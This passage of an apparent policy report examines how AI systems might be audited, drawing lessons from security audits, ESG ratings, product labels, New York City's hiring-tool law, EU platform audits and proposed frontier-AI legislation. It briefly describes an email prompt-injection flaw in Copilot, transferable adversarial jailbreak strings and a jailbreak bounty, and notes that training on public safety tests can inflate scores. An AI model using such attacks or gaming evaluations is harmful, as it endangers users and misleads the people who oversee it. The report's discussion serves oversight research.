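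The FTC can also act when a company has promised nothing, if its practices are likely to harm consumers and the benefits do not outweigh the harm. It used this unfairness theory against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer that protected customers' card details poorly. The 2005 settlement required an outside audit of the company's security every two years for twenty years. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) counts dozens of security and privacy cases over two decades, many of which ended with compulsory outside audits.

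These audits have a mixed record. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, found the company's controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The audits missed the problem, but breaking an FTC order carries heavy penalties, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

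Existing law against deception applies to AI. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold an AI-text detector, of advertising 98% accuracy when testing had found 53% on general writing. The case was easy because Workado had published a number. AI Now observes that makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make specific claims about their products, and enforcement against false claims gives them another reason to avoid specific ones.

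Commenters disagreed over how far to copy cybersecurity and privacy practice. Some thought it was the wrong model for AI. Others thought it could already accommodate AI, since courts and companies had refined it over many years and programmes for certifying auditors existed. A third group wanted to adapt it, with yearly audits, red-teaming, rewards for finding flaws and a shared list of AI vulnerabilities.

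The NTIA sided mainly with the adapters and especially liked the rewards. But it rejected a policy based entirely on voluntary practice and wanted some measures to be compulsory, depending on risk. The voluntary cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, illustrates why, because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, even when other people bear that risk.

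### Cataloguing and patching a model's failures

In a bug bounty programme, a company lists the products that outsiders may attack, promises not to sue those who follow the rules, and pays for each flaw they find. The finder normally keeps the flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. The flaw then gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw a standard name. In 2021, for example, researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free program used inside a huge number of other products. Its entry, CVE-2021-44228, identified the affected versions. Volunteers released a corrected version, and companies could search their machines for the affected ones and replace them.

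Some failures of AI products fit this system well. In 2025 Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that let an attacker use an email to make the company's Copilot assistant leak a user's data. The entry referred to a particular product, and Microsoft could change the software around the model.

A model that gives dangerous answers when a user finds the right wording is harder to treat this way, because it has no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can train the model to refuse that wording, but a paraphrase may still work, and the extra training may make the model refuse harmless questions. The same trick may work on competitors' products. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to generate strings of odd-looking text that overcame safety training, and found that the strings also worked, at very different rates, on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and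 Anthropic.

Bounties can still find such failures. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a version of its Claude model with filters meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who took part over about a week, four got through all eight levels, one of them using a single method throughout. Anthropic paid out $55,000. It got specific attacks to study, but could not establish from the exercise how many others remained.

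A CVE-style entry for a model would therefore need a different form. It might record that an attack method succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts on a given version and in 2 of 100 after retraining. That would be a useful record of an improvement, but users could not treat the problem as fixed, whereas they can after replacing Log4j. Publishing the method would also help attackers for as long as it kept working. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, the vulnerable copies would stay in circulation.

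### Human rights and sustainability assessments

Companies also commission assessments of their human rights impacts and their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The report presents these assessments as a warning for AI policy. NTIA's *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024) describes both as less mature than financial auditing.

Human rights assessments follow non-binding principles that the United Nations endorsed in 2011. The assessor works out whose rights a business could affect, consults those people and ranks the possible harms by how grave they are, how many people they reach and whether they can be undone. The company is then supposed to act on the worst ones first. Several commenters wanted to fold AI into this process to spare staff from doing several assessments in parallel. The State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) instead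 fitted human rights into NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that supported a combined method, admitted that nobody agreed on how to identify and assess these risks.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six leading environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their scores for the same companies had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in how the agencies measured the same things explained 56% of the divergence, differences in what they chose to cover explained 38%, and differences in weighting explained 6%. A list of topics for AI audits, like the one in the NTIA's report, would not by itself prevent similar disagreement. Two auditors could both examine "fairness" and reach opposite conclusions because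 one compared pass rates across groups and the other compared errors.

When ESG auditors cannot measure an outcome, they often judge the company's process instead. A clothing brand may not know the conditions in every workshop that supplies it, so it attests that it made its best efforts, for instance by auditing its suppliers. The NTIA thought AI evaluators might also judge process on questions such as where training data came from and who labelled it. Judging process is reasonable as a last resort, but a good process on paper is weak evidence of a good outcome. In August 2012 auditors certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

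The NTIA also drew a more hopeful lesson from ESG reporting, which it said had quickly become more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reports. Good evidence supported this in 2024. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which had modelled itself on the bodies that write accounting rules, had become part of a single international board, which had published its first standards in June 2023.

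The NTIA's American example of government pressure was an SEC rule on climate disclosure, which the commissioners adopted by three votes to two on 6 March 2024. The rule would have required companies to disclose matters such as greenhouse gas emissions and the financial effects of severe weather, but it never took effect. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended it on 4 April 2024, eight days after the NTIA's report came out. The commission stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025 and proposed repealing it in May 2026, according to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). It appears not to have taken a final vote since.

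The SEC now holds that the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority, cost too much for the information it produced, and departed from the principle that companies disclose what matters to their own investors. Public pension managers disagreed and told the commission that the information was valuable and not always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

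Other sources of pressure have weakened too. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked California from enforcing its law on climate-related financial risk while a challenge was pending, and the law was still on hold in June 2026, according to Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The SEC has also moved to make it harder for shareholders to press companies through proposals at annual meetings. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) describes these proposals as non-binding but hard for companies to ignore. In Europe, legislators agreed in late 2025 to limit compulsory sustainability reports to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

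The international standards still exist, so the NTIA was right that methods can converge, but it wrongly assumed that the duty to use them would last. AI audits could face the same problem, because the NTIA wanted agencies to impose them under "existing and/or new authorities". If an agency reads an old statute too broadly in order to cover AI, its rule is open to the same objection that the SEC now makes to its own rule, and a later administration can drop the requirement without an act of Congress.

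### Nutrition labels and Energy Star

Labels are a milder measure because they leave the decision to the buyer. According to FedScoop, the NTIA's proposed AI labels, modelled on the Nutrition Facts panel, would list the type of model, the base model it is built on, how long the company keeps data and whether a human is involved. The software company Twilio had already designed a similar label.

The proposed AI label's resemblance to a food label is partly visual. A shopper can compare two soups because "sodium" means the same thing on both tins and a laboratory can measure it. FDA rules require a sample from twelve randomly chosen cases, and a food breaks the law if it contains over 20% more sodium than its label declares. Most entries on the AI label are descriptions. A hospital could use them to find out whether a supplier keeps patients' data, but it could not tell from "human in the loop: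 yes" how long that person has to check each output.

Alan Davidson, the head of the NTIA, preferred the example of Energy Star, the government label for efficient appliances. He described it as a good case of government helping consumers find trustworthy products, according to Communications Daily (2024). Unlike a nutrition panel, Energy Star is pass-fail. To earn the label, a refrigerator must beat the legal minimum for efficiency by a set margin in a standard laboratory test of its electricity use.

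Energy efficiency can be measured, but the Energy Star programme had largely relied on manufacturers to report their own results. In 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for the label for 20 fictitious products and obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began requiring tests in accredited laboratories and follow-up checks on products already on sale.

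No laboratory could measure a chatbot's trustworthiness in the same way, because trustworthiness has no unit. A developer could test the model on a public set of safety questions and print the score, but it could also train the model on those questions. The score would then be little evidence of how the model answers other questions.

Labels are more promising for narrower AI products. Engineers measure speech transcription by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average rate of 0.19 for white speakers and 0.35 for Black speakers. Buyers could compare products by this rate if labels gave it separately for different groups of speakers.

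## What happened when audits of algorithms and AI were tried

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has required bias audits of software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

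The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the ratio is the group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the most successful group. A tool that passes 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84, for Black applicants. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of a pass rate.

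Comparing how often each group scores above the median can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants take a test, and 500 from each group score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of those are white, Black applicants get interviews at a third of the white rate.

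The city also set no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The city defined the measurement without setting an acceptable level, which is the gap Goodman expected technical standards bodies to leave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells software for these audits, also report problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the audits include.

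For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for published audits from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that its tool is exempt without telling anyone. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses an exempt one or is breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the employer's discretion as "unfettered" and cites a separate count of only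 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had better access. In December 2025 he published a review that called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

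The department relied heavily on complaints but had received two in two years. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that carried the comptroller's announcement, notes that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, so they don't know to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

The comptroller's review is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the students' search, because his staff could examine the department's own work. It can't be used to estimate the citywide rate of violations, because it covered only 32 companies and its 17 findings are only potential breaches. Neither study tested whether the tools discriminate. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's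 recommendations.

### Europe's platform audits

The European Union gave companies less room to exempt themselves. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets its duties under the act, including its duties concerning recommendation algorithms.

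These audits closely follow the model of financial audits. The audit report for Google's app store (Google, 2025) begins with management's statement on its compliance with each duty, followed by an assurance report from independent accountants. EU rules require "reasonable assurance", the level that investors get for a company's accounts. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, then an overall opinion.

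| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published audits | 19 | 21 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions come from Compact's *From regulation to reality* and *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, and the percentages come from KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms. One negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative, so the two sets of figures can both be right. If auditors reached 50 independent conclusions per platform, each with a 6% chance of being negative, about 95% of platforms would receive a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one lapse from a platform with twenty.

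The individual conclusions are more useful, but auditors were most lenient on the most important duties. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights and public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines all 19 reports from the first round, 17 of them by Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk and had matched each risk to a countermeasure, then gave a positive conclusion.

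For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the auditors said a particular feature should have been assessed, because that would have required a view on what counts as critical. Albert attributes this caution to the lack of benchmarks, which leaves platforms largely free to define the standards they are judged by.

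Auditors also disagreed about simpler duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers label paid content. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they seemed to understand the duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others. Ratings of companies' environmental and social performance diverged for similar reasons.

In some cases auditors gave no conclusion. An industry group that includes Ernst & Young, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating because, it said, the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to judge duties on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suspects that fear of liability also influenced the group's advice.

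X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. For instance, X had claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 without any withheld conclusions, so replacing negative conclusions with withheld ones, as happened at X, would probably look like an improvement.

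Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. A company may have good reasons to change, and some EU audit rules require it, but X's choice looks very much like the leniency-shopping that researchers have found among drivers choosing a garage for emissions tests. The audits still gave the public evidence about X that it would not otherwise have had. In December 2025 the Commission relied on its own findings to fine X €120 million for breaking transparency duties.

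The audits show little sign so far of having improved how platforms handle systemic risk. European Partnership for Democracy's *The Digital Services Act* compares the platforms' first two sets of risk assessments and finds "no meaningful evolution" in how they treat threats to elections and public debate.

### Assurance levels for frontier AI

In both regimes, it was unclear how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserved. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make this explicit for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

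| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
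| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

In the earlier example, a developer claims that its chatbot gives dangerous answers to at most 1% of questions about medicines. At AAL-1, an auditor would test the chatbot and largely take the developer's word for everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the developer's own tests, to see whether it had picked the favorable ones, and check that the audited model was the one customers were using.

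Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The public chatbot may be well guarded while staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The developer may also give the chatbot a new tool after the audit, or store the model where a thief could copy it and run it without the chatbot's filters.

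Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. The auditor's finding on medicines would expire when the developer replaced the model. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as who can block a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes in between. This handles constant updates better than a yearly report does, but it works only if the auditor learns of every important change. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly depend on the developer for that information.

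The paper also calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. The developer could protect its secrets without blocking the audit, for instance by having auditors read documents on its premises. If it refused access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

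Much of this is still a plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They report that auditors had already run early pilots at AAL-1, and they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. One method for protecting both sides' secrets had worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customer used. Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models and might carry out such audits, so they know the practical obstacles but also have a stake in demand for audits.

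### American policy after January 2025

By then, the federal government was moving away from the NTIA's recommendations. The agency's report had built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed agencies to develop tests and standards for AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some requirements for the government's own systems remained, in a different form. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to have someone independent review their assessments of its effects.

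The NTIA recommended more disclosure in 2024, but in December 2025 it was given a role in penalising some states for requiring it. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution. The head of the NTIA was to issue a notice within 90 days making states with onerous laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband money, according to POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*.

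The threat has developed slowly. In June 2026 the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). At the end of September, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Meanwhile, states considered requiring AI audits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire an auditor.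 New York's legislators also passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but dropped it after months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the developer, gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially followed its own safety framework.

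A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Frontier AI has no such standards yet, and auditors have until 2028 to agree on some.

### Licensed or self-certified auditors

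The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, goes further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo a yearly audit against their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation".

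This organisation would judge whether the framework itself was good enough by assessing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These risks are chiefly incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The FDA makes a similar judgement about medicines, using clinical trials. An AI evaluator would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of a biological attack. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own methods, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate.

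The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to alert the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could then suspend the model. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though perhaps a weak one, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier might go unpunished for years.

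OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it needs records made at the time of each decision and more independent verification. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

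In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would require outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. But these evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They would need no licence and could certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The department could never set standards for them. To block a model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

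Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that such evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The lenient audits that polluters bought in Gujarat support his prediction. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

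Licensing would solve only part of the problem, because under both bills the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, though the fee could not depend on the result. Financial auditors already work on those terms. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent, but it would not adopt the Gujarat researchers' method of assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

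Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that would be overridden. If either bill passed before 2028, the first legally required audits of frontier developers in the United States would probably take place under federal rules, and Illinois's audits might never begin.
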